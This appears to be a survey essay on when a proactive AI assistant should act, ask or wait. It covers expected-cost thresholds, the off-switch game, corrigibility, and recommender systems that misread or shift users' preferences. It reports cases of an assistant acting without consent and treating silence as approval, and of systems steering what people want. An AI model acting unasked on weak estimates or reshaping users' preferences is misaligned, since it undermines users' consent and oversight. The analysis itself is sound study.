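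Harari and Amir suggest that an assistant could reduce self-threat by praising the user's work before offering to improve it. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted flattering models more, and they worry that an agreeable tone weakens independent judgement. A request that opens with a compliment may well be easier to accept, including when it is wrong.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

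Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections that someone who favours initiative might raise. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reply that people rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust.

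The third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues think this hasn't been shown, and add that users have conflicting needs, so an agent flexible enough to serve them all will sometimes fail. A defender of assistants that act unasked could argue more modestly that if the assistant makes fewer mistakes than a tired user would catch or cause, the user is better off letting it act. That is an empirical question for each task, and it could easily be true of refunds but not of messages to clients.

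Much of the rest of the dispute is factual too. Researchers can measure whether people read approval requests, whether users catch more errors when asked a question than when shown an approval button, and whether someone who has delegated their billing for two years can still spot a wrong fee. They can also measure how often an assistant's prediction matches what the user would have answered.

No measurement of that kind would settle whether Instinct wronged Stanton. Two people could agree that the email was harmless and that Stanton would have approved it, but disagree about whether she should have had the chance to approve it. They could also disagree about how much it matters to keep the skill of doing one's own billing. Mitchell and colleagues value that skill because oversight depends on it, but some illustrators would gladly give it up and accept an occasional wrong invoice.

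Whether people read what they approve matters even to those who hold the consent view on principle. If the illustrator approves the invoice without reading it, the assistant has a recorded approval, but the illustrator has not made the decision the rule was supposed to protect.

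## Choosing by expected cost whether to act, ask or wait

If an assistant always asks before acting, users will approve some requests without considering them, but if it never asks, it will sometimes do things they didn't want, such as sending an invoice. On a third view, the assistant should follow no fixed rule but estimate in each case what the user stands to gain or lose if it acts, asks or stays quiet, and choose the best option. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies this to programming assistants, which can notify the developer, ask a question, prepare a draft or stay silent. The assistant picks the option whose expected benefit most exceeds the disruption of interrupting the developer at that moment, and stays silent if no option is worth the interruption.

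An assistant that chooses by expected cost can treat a price-match refund and an invoice to a friend differently without a separate rule for each. But someone has to supply the numbers for the calculation.

### The threshold for acting

The idea is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that worked with Outlook. When someone read an email, LookOut estimated from the message's text how likely they were to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the reader, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

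Horvitz compares four outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action, compared with doing nothing, and *C* the cost of an unwanted one, also compared with doing nothing. On average, acting is then worth

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

This is positive, so acting beats doing nothing, when

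*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrong action would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the assistant should act whenever it is more than 50% sure the action is right. If the harm would be nine times as large as the good, the assistant needs to be more than 90% sure.

The threshold for acting depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is worse for someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that a missed opportunity is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. The program can also ask. A needless question usually does less harm than a wrong action, but asking first makes a right action slightly less valuable because the user has to answer. There are therefore two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

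### Separating need from acceptance

LookOut worked with a single probability, but someone can need help and still not want the help on offer. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an assistant that estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help now, and that the user would accept this particular offer. It speaks up only if

*p*(accept) ≥ *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *p*(need) × *C*(missed help)).

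If the user certainly needs help, the threshold is the same as before, with the cost of missed help in place of *B*. The less likely the user is to need help, the surer the assistant must be that the user will accept it. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50% when need is certain and 80% when the chance of need is 25%. When the estimated chance of acceptance is close to the threshold, the assistant reasons for longer before deciding, which it did in about 11% of cases.

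Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way, with the larger DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher. They tested it on 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life. Three language models judged by majority vote whether help was needed and likely to be accepted, and their judgments matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time.

| Model | Share of wanted help it offered | Share of its offers that were unwanted |
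| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 52% |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive, trained earlier for proactive help | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 74% | 27% |
| PRISM | 99% | 23% |

Much of the drop from 50% to 23% comes from starting with a better model. Before any training, only 27% of Qwen3-8B's offers were unwanted, though it missed a quarter of the chances to help. Ordinary training on the unfiltered data fixed the misses and left unwanted offers at about 28%. PRISM's own methods therefore account for roughly five percentage points of the drop. Human experts were slightly harsher, judging 26% of PRISM's offers unwanted, compared with 30% of DeepSeek-R1's.

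The case for two separate estimates is stronger. When Fu and colleagues had the assistant rely on the acceptance estimate alone, 62.5% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 29% when it relied on need alone. They explain the first result by noting that people often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed. If so, a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that people welcomed the interruption.

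It is also not entirely clear which threshold the researchers tested. In an appendix on one of their summary measures, they give a formula from their code in which the threshold rises with need instead of falling, and they say all reported results used it. If that includes the main comparison, the results support careful training and separate estimates but do little to confirm the formula in which the threshold falls.

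### What changes when the user may not notice

PRISM made offers, which a user can ignore, and LookOut's mistakes appeared on the screen in front of the person they affected. Neither design had to allow for a mistake that the user never sees. An invoice goes to someone else, so the cost of a wrong one depends heavily on whether the illustrator finds out in time. If *n* is the notice rate, the cost of a wrong action becomes

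*C* = *n* × (cost if noticed) + (1 − *n*) × (cost if not noticed).

An example with invented values shows how much this matters. Suppose that sending a wanted invoice scores 5 points for the illustrator. A wrong invoice scores −10 if the illustrator notices and quickly apologises, and −200 if they don't notice and lose the client. The assistant's guesses about unbilled work are right 90% of the time. Asking scores −1 because it takes some of the illustrator's attention, and waiting scores 0.

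| | Notice rate 0.9 | Notice rate 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost of a wrong invoice (*C*) | 29 | 124 |
| Threshold for acting rather than waiting | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Value of acting | +1.6 | −7.9 |
| Value of asking, if the illustrator considers every answer | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Value of asking, if the illustrator approves 60% of wrong proposals unread | +1.8 | −3.9 |
| Value of waiting | 0 | 0 |

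With a notice rate of 0.9, *C* is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29, and the threshold is 29 / 34, or about 0.85. The assistant is 90% sure, so acting beats waiting by an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 29 = 1.6 points. With a notice rate of 0.4, *C* is 124 and the threshold is about 0.96, so the same assistant, still 90% sure, loses the illustrator an average of 7.9 points each time it acts. The break-even notice rate is about 0.82, so an illustrator who misses at least one wrong invoice in five would be better off if the assistant did nothing.

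Asking is the best option in both columns if the illustrator thinks about every answer. The assistant then sends all the right invoices and none of the wrong ones. Subtracting 1 point for the question gives an expected score of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5.

Asking can become worse than waiting if the illustrator approves proposals without reading them. If the illustrator approves 60% of wrong proposals unread, then 6% of all proposals are wrong and still go out. At a notice rate of 0.4, each of those loses 124 points on average, so asking is worth 4.5 − 1 − 0.06 × 124 = −3.9, and waiting is the best of the three options. At that notice rate, asking beats waiting only if the illustrator approves fewer than about 28% of wrong proposals unread.

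The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to notice a wrong invoice whether or not they approved it. Approving it could make them more likely to notice, because they at least know that an invoice went out, or less likely, because they may feel that they have already checked it.

### How sure must the assistant be before it stops asking?

The threshold for acting rather than asking differs from the one for acting rather than waiting. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives it for an agent that can either act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. If the person's time costs *c* and a wrong action costs *w*, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *c* / *w*. For the invoice, with a question costing 1 point, the threshold is 97% when the illustrator notices most mistakes and 99% when they notice few.

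This assumes that the person decides correctly. Allowing for unread approvals changes the picture a good deal:

| Notice rate | Wrong proposals approved unread | Wait if less sure than | Ask in between | Act if surer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | None | 20% | 20–97% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 82% | 82–91% | 91% |
| 0.4 | None | 20% | 20–99% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 95% | 95–98% | 98% |

Asking is the right choice across most of the assistant's range of confidence if the illustrator is attentive, but only in a narrow band if the illustrator is inattentive. Below that band, an inattentive illustrator would approve too many bad invoices. Above it, asking would catch too few mistakes to be worth the trouble. Doubt about whether people read what they approve is therefore a reason to wait more often in uncertain cases and to act slightly more often in near-certain ones.

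The calculation compares sending an invoice, proposing a finished one and leaving the matter alone, but the assistant could also wait and send only an alert. This would save the illustrator less work, but a wrong guess would do almost no harm. Horvitz recommends scaling back in this way. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose, on the principle that it is better to do less and get it right.

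Tang and colleagues add that an assistant that stays silent now can still speak later. The editor might write tomorrow to ask where the invoice is, or to thank the illustrator again for the favour. The invoice example sets the value of waiting at zero, which ignores the chance of learning something like this and makes waiting look slightly worse than it is.

### What a question is worth

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a procedure for language models:

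1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It works out the expected value of the best action it could take now.
3. For each question it might ask, it imagines the possible answers, revises its probabilities after each one, and works out the value of the best action it could then take.
4. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement, provided the improvement exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

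In the invoice example, an answer from an attentive illustrator raises the value of the best decision to 4.5 points, before deducting points for asking. At a notice rate of 0.9, the assistant's best choice without asking is to act, for 1.6 points, so the answer is worth 2.9. At a notice rate of 0.4, its best choice is to wait, for 0 points, so the answer is worth 4.5. A question is therefore worth more to someone who rarely catches mistakes afterwards, as long as they read the question.

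Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and asking cost. In all of these tasks, the user had already asked for something, and the procedure started from a known set of possible goals or from a request with some details missing. But an assistant looking at the March cover has to think of the possibility that the work was a favour before it can estimate how likely that is.

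### The off-switch game

The same logic can explain why an assistant would let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

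Suppose the human knows *U* and always chooses well. They allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. By deferring, the robot keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so it never does worse than by acting or switching itself off. It does strictly better whenever it thinks *U* could be positive or negative. The robot needs no separate rule requiring it to obey, because it can infer from a refusal that the action was a bad idea.

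With the invoice values and a notice rate of 0.9, acting is worth 1.6 points and deferring is worth 4.5, if asking loses no points. The difference of 2.9 is the average loss that the illustrator's refusals prevent. This difference shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and a robot that is fully certain gains nothing by deferring.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that the gain from deferring is

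*σ*² × (how strongly approval depends on *U*) − |*μ*| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The robot gains from deferring to a human only if the benefit of consulting someone who knows better is larger than what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. That benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty.

In their main model of human error, people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. But a user who approves everything without reading approves a ruinous invoice as readily as a correct one. Their approval doesn't depend on *U*, so the first term is zero. They never overrule the robot, so the second term is also zero. Asking such a user therefore gives the same result as acting, but adds the cost of the question.

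A user who never sees the assistant's proposal provides no information. Treating their silence as consent amounts to acting late, while treating it as refusal amounts to waiting. LookOut treated silence as refusal. When a user ignored its question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Mistaken approvals can also mislead the assistant about what the user wants. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that a robot which wrongly assumes people choose well will learn false lessons when someone approves a subtly harmful plan. An illustrator who absent-mindedly approves the invoice for the favour would teach the assistant to bill for favours.

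Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that asking has no downside. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. When asking has a downside, even an ideal robot will sometimes act without asking. Gleave prefers this to constant requests for approval, provided the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure.

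### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human has all the relevant knowledge. With the March cover, that knowledge is split, because the illustrator remembers the coffee and the assistant has the records. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when knowledge is split this way, it can be a mistake for the assistant to always defer to the human, even if the human reasons perfectly.

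In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and can't tell the person which code it has, someone on version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and someone on version 2.0 should agree. Always asking then averages +1. The pair can raise that to +1.75 if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, which risks only a small loss.

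Garber and colleagues prove that if an assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. For the invoice, this favours a proposal that lists the delivery email, the missing invoice and the usual fee over simply asking for permission to send it. The illustrator can then consider the records alongside their own memory of the coffee. But Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, makes it best for the assistant to defer less often.

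### Can the assistant be trusted with the sums?

The main objection to this approach is that it relies on the assistant's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and that estimate may be wrong too. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time about unbilled work but believes it is right 99.5% of the time. At a notice rate of 0.4, it would expect a question to prevent only 0.005 × 124 = 0.62 points of harm, which is less than the 1 point lost by asking. So it acts, expecting to gain about 4.4 points, but loses 7.9 on average. *Act or Escalate?* proves more generally that expected cost rises with the systematic bias in an agent's confidence, with overconfident agents acting too often and underconfident ones asking too often.

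Models seem to apply the decision rule reasonably well. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. They quite consistently accepted when their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined when it was below, so their decisions were about as good as their estimates.

PRISM shows how bad probability estimates can make a good formula perform poorly. When Fu and colleagues applied the need-based threshold to the model before training, it had an F1 score of 70, against 81 for a plain 50% cut-off. F1 combines the share of chances to help that were caught with the accuracy of the offers made. A threshold based on costs alone caught only 39% of the chances to help. Fu and colleagues blame poorly calibrated probabilities.

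Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) found something similar for questions in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, which tested eight models as customer-service agents with simulated users. They scored, out of 100, how much attention the agents' questions demanded. Agents that asked only when they estimated that the answer would justify the burden on the user demanded no less attention than agents that could ask freely (30.7 compared with 29.5). A fixed cap of one to three questions cut the score to 13.7 on average.

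The test was somewhat unfair to Dong and colleagues, because Zhang's version measured how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the final decision. Under the cap, agents kept 86–94% of their task score but only 49–80% of the gain from asking questions. The benefit of asking also varied widely between models. On telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 32 points from them, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points. Better models may therefore need less restraint. Zhang and colleagues found that the most efficient askers did best with caps of two or three questions, while the others did best with one.

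Defenders of the cost-based view can reply that fixed rules also rely on estimates. Horvitz observes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming some set of costs and benefits. The rule "always ask before sending", for example, makes sense if wrong emails do serious harm and people read the question. Writing the estimates down at least lets someone dispute them.

Users and developers can also supply some of the numbers. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or just set the two thresholds. The illustrator could tell an assistant that offending an editor is far worse than being paid late. Fu and colleagues keep the decision to speak separate from the model's skill at writing a response, so a developer can change how heavily each mistake counts without retraining the model. Developers can also check the probabilities against outcomes. After Fu and colleagues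 rescaled PRISM's estimates using a separate set of judged examples, the average gap between predicted and actual acceptance fell from 13% to 7%.

Tang and colleagues rule out any action that lacks permission, whatever its expected benefit, and any action whose chance of causing severe harm exceeds a fixed level. This would satisfy much of the consent view, since a user could withhold permission to send anything unapproved, and the assistant would compare expected costs only for the remaining actions. It wouldn't help a user who gave broad permission without thinking of favours.

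These replies work better for costs than for the notice rate. The illustrator can say how much they value a client but can't know how many mistakes they miss, and the assistant can't tell from the illustrator's silence either. A developer could estimate the rate by asking some users to review a sample of their assistant's past actions and say which they had known about and which were wrong. Without that estimate, an assistant that assumes its user is attentive will set its threshold for acting too low for users who aren't.

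## What recommender systems show about guessing what people want

An assistant guesses what a user wants mostly from what that user has done before. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products to show someone, have used the same kind of evidence since the 1990s, on a far larger scale. Researchers have therefore had time to check how good the guesses are and whether people can correct the bad ones.

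### From a click to a prediction

Early recommenders relied on ratings that people gave deliberately. Later ones turned to implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, viewing time or silence that a system reads as evidence of what someone wants. A social media feed turns this behaviour into a ranking roughly as follows:

1. The system records what it showed each person and what they did next.
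2. A model learns from these records to predict how likely a person is to respond to a new post in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.
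5. The person's responses to those posts join the records, and the cycle repeats.

Developers choose the weights, and their choice affects which posts rank highest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If someone has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 1% chance of replying to it, weights of 1 for likes and 27 for replies give the photo a score of 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. An infuriating political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 1.08 = 1.13, so it ranks above the photo.

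Recommender systems can predict behaviour well without modelling the reasons for it. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) points out that most recommenders built on language models still use the same behaviour logs as older ones. The predictions also tend to work only for the activity they came from. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) notes that a model of someone's next click doesn't carry over to a task that depends on their personal goals. A proactive assistant constantly has to infer people's goals from what they did in other activities. An illustrator's quick replies to an editor might suggest that the editor matters to them, but don't show whether the illustrator wants to bill her for the March cover.

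### The potato chip problem

People also do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In one model of platform use, a person has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and the forward-looking self's wishes count as the person's real ones. A visit to a platform then has two phases. In the first, the person still wants to be there. Each item is worth *v* to them on average, but consuming it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, they still want more with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.

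After that they have had enough and would like to leave. But each item has a probability *p* of pulling them straight on to the next one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one is a pure loss of *W*. Altogether:

average items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the average benefit would be negative, the forward-looking self stays away altogether. The table uses invented values, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

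| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit to the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds their interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 (they quit) |

The platform can measure how many items people view but not how much they benefit, so it can't distinguish the second row from the third. If its developers keep making the content more moreish, visits lengthen to 15 items, at which point the person gets no benefit. Any further increase in moreishness makes them quit. The developers would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

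The platform in this model aims only to make people happy, not to sell advertising. It goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they do. Moreish content isn't always bad. In a version of the model where more moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

The illustrator might have the same problem with work, accepting every rush job within minutes and regretting it by the evening. An assistant that learned from their sent mail would correctly predict that they would accept the next rush job, and would accept it for them.

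### What Twitter's ranking chose

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between what people did on Twitter and what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them from view as it did. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

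Participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the ranked political tweets lower than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets it selected.

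The newest tweets were a demanding comparison because they came from accounts participants had chosen to follow. Even so, judging by participants' own reports, prediction added very little to that explicit choice.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and unlike people normally reading Twitter, they judged about twenty tweets in a row. People may also report preferences they wish they had. The study therefore doesn't prove that the stated answers were the true preferences, but it does show that the two measures can give different results for the same tweets.

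Epstein and colleagues found a related gap on X in the autumn of 2024. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts available to those users. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted conflicted slightly with users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication Republicans showed a very slight match.

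Replies may explain part of this. People tended to like and repost things that fit their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that went against theirs. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. Their evidence is thin (961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people), and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. An assistant could easily make the same mistake if the illustrator's longest emails went to the client they most wanted to drop.

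### Short menus and silent users

A click shows at most that someone preferred one item to the others on the screen. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) build this into their model of a recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where the user always picks from a list the system has drawn up. If an assistant offers the illustrator a firm reminder and a firmer one to send to a late payer, and the illustrator chooses the first, the assistant learns which email they prefer, but not whether they would rather phone.

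A lack of complaints is even harder to interpret. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines data on 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The median user watched 4,623 videos during the study period, but only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on even one video, for example by reporting it or asking for no more like it. The rest were probably not happy with everything they saw.

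Some people stay silent because they don't know they can object. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% had never heard of its "Not interested" button. Others presumably know about such buttons but don't think a dull video is worth the trouble of clicking one.

### Do the correction buttons work?

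In *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls. They analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The button was randomly set either to send YouTube one of four existing signals or, for a control group, to do nothing (Mozilla, *Quantitative study*). In nearly seven months, 6,147 people used the button to reject 30,314 videos, or about five each.

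The researchers counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos for this purpose. Mozilla reports how many bad recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the button that did nothing:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
| --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
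| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure, since someone who rejects one video about a medical emergency may still want to see others. Ricks and McCrosky concede that a single rejection may not justify hiding a topic, and that what people watch afterwards may justify showing it again.

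Liu and colleagues got a very different result with simulated users. Each automated account watched 40 videos on one political or religious theme, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that theme from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" whenever the theme appeared on the homepage removed 88% of the homepage recommendations on that theme. No method significantly reduced the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

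The two studies collected their data within months of each other, so a change to the button is unlikely to explain the difference. The automated accounts pressed it every time and watched nothing else on the theme. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to and otherwise used YouTube as usual. They also saw recommendations beside videos, where Liu and colleagues found the controls did little. The button seems to work for people who use it persistently and consistently, but most people don't use it that way.

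A newer test on TikTok shows that the effect of a user's objection may not last. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped every video, and 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". That last figure is about the level of an account with no history. The "Not Interested" button is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press.

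After 200 videos of objecting, some accounts began to watch the topic again. If they had objected only by skipping videos, they soon saw more of the topic than accounts that kept objecting did in 11 of 15 runs. If they had used the button, this happened in 5 of 15. TikTok isn't obviously wrong to respond this way, since people do regain old interests, but someone trying to give up betting videos may have meant the earlier refusal to cover moments of weakness too. An assistant could avoid the problem by treating an instruction as binding until the user withdraws it, as Tang and colleagues' ledger of permissions does.

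### When the system changes what people want

So far the person's wishes have been fixed, but Carroll and colleagues consider what happens when recommendations change them. In their model, a person's preferences shift a little after each list they see. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them. A system that learns to maximise engagement over months therefore has an incentive to move people towards those preferences, even if no developer intended it. The usual measures would not reveal the change, because the person stays engaged throughout.

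To detect a recommender's influence on a person's preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare how much the person values the items they chose with how much they would have valued them without that influence. If someone rates their evening's videos 8 out of 10 but would otherwise have rated them 3, the gap of 5 is a warning sign. Nobody can observe the preferences the person would have had, so the researchers estimate them by simulating a recommender that picks at random.

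In their simulation, the system that optimised for the long term pushed everyone's preferences towards the same point. A system that optimised only for the next choice did this less. A third, which was penalised for shifting preferences, still kept people engaged. On the researchers' measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one.

All of these users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders cause unwanted shifts in practice. Their measure can also flag welcome changes, such as a taste for jazz picked up from a playlist.

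If assistants have a similar effect, it will be hard to see in their accuracy figures. Suppose the illustrator's assistant always bills on the day a job ends and demands payment within two weeks. After a year, the illustrator may think of this as their own way of doing business. The assistant's predictions would then be more accurate, but partly because the illustrator had changed to match them.

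### Asking people what they want

Developers of recommenders know that clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction, and some now ask viewers directly. Kuaishou shows some viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" after they have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of people click on it. That is less than one response for every 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the clicks would outweigh the answers.

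Li and colleagues gave users' answers about their satisfaction a separate part of the model, so that the much larger volume of behavioural data couldn't overwhelm them, and used that part to adjust the main ranking. The system improved measures of satisfaction in live tests, and Kuaishou now uses it. The answers also agreed with behaviour to a considerable extent. People who said they were satisfied with a video showed more signs of interest in it than they did in videos on average. Implicit feedback is therefore useful, even though it misleads in particular cases.

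TikTok's gains from surveys were smaller. *USM* (2024) describes a model that corrects for which users answer surveys and which videos they have the chance to see. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

Following people's stated wishes can have side effects too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said they wanted, the tweets shown were less angry and less partisan, mostly because the re-ranking dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level.

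With language models, systems can also ask people to describe what they want in their own words. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds for the social network Bluesky from such descriptions, so that people can ask for what they would want on reflection rather than what catches their eye in the moment. *PILOT* (2025) adds a visible list of the preferences behind a feed. Each entry shows its source, and users can edit it, remove it or return to an earlier version. A list like this would suit an assistant well, since the illustrator could find and delete the assistant's false belief before it led to an invoice.

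But people are not very good at writing such descriptions. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed. A language model then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% had no preference. Others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone. Their preferences split almost evenly, so the interviewer's questions seem to explain why more of the interviewed group preferred the later feed.

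An interview like this could have prevented the mistaken invoice. The illustrator might tell a new assistant to bill for all finished work, forgetting about favours. If the assistant asked, "Do you ever work for free?", they would probably say yes and could add an exception. The assistant would ask only once, while the illustrator was thinking about billing, and the exception would cover every later favour. This would work only if the assistant came up with the question. Even after the interview, 29% of Popowski's interviewed participants preferred their earlier feed.

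### When there is nothing to skip

A bad recommendation usually wastes a second or two. The person skips it, and the system uses the skip as feedback, as the TikTok accounts showed. A proactive assistant that only makes suggestions or prepares drafts gets the same kind of feedback, because the illustrator can dismiss an alert or delete a draft. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users and then had it adapt to individuals through simple feedback on its behaviour. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. However, they were there to judge its responses, so the study provides little evidence about actions that a user never sees.

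When an assistant sends an editor an invoice without asking the user, it removes the user's chance to say no. If it then treats the user's silence as consent, it records an unnoticed mistake as a success. The editor might even pay out of embarrassment, which would look like confirmation that sending it was right.

The effect on the assistant's record is easy to calculate. If it is right in a share *p* of its actions and the user notices and reports a share *n* of the errors, its apparent accuracy is

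1 − (1 − *p*) × *n*.

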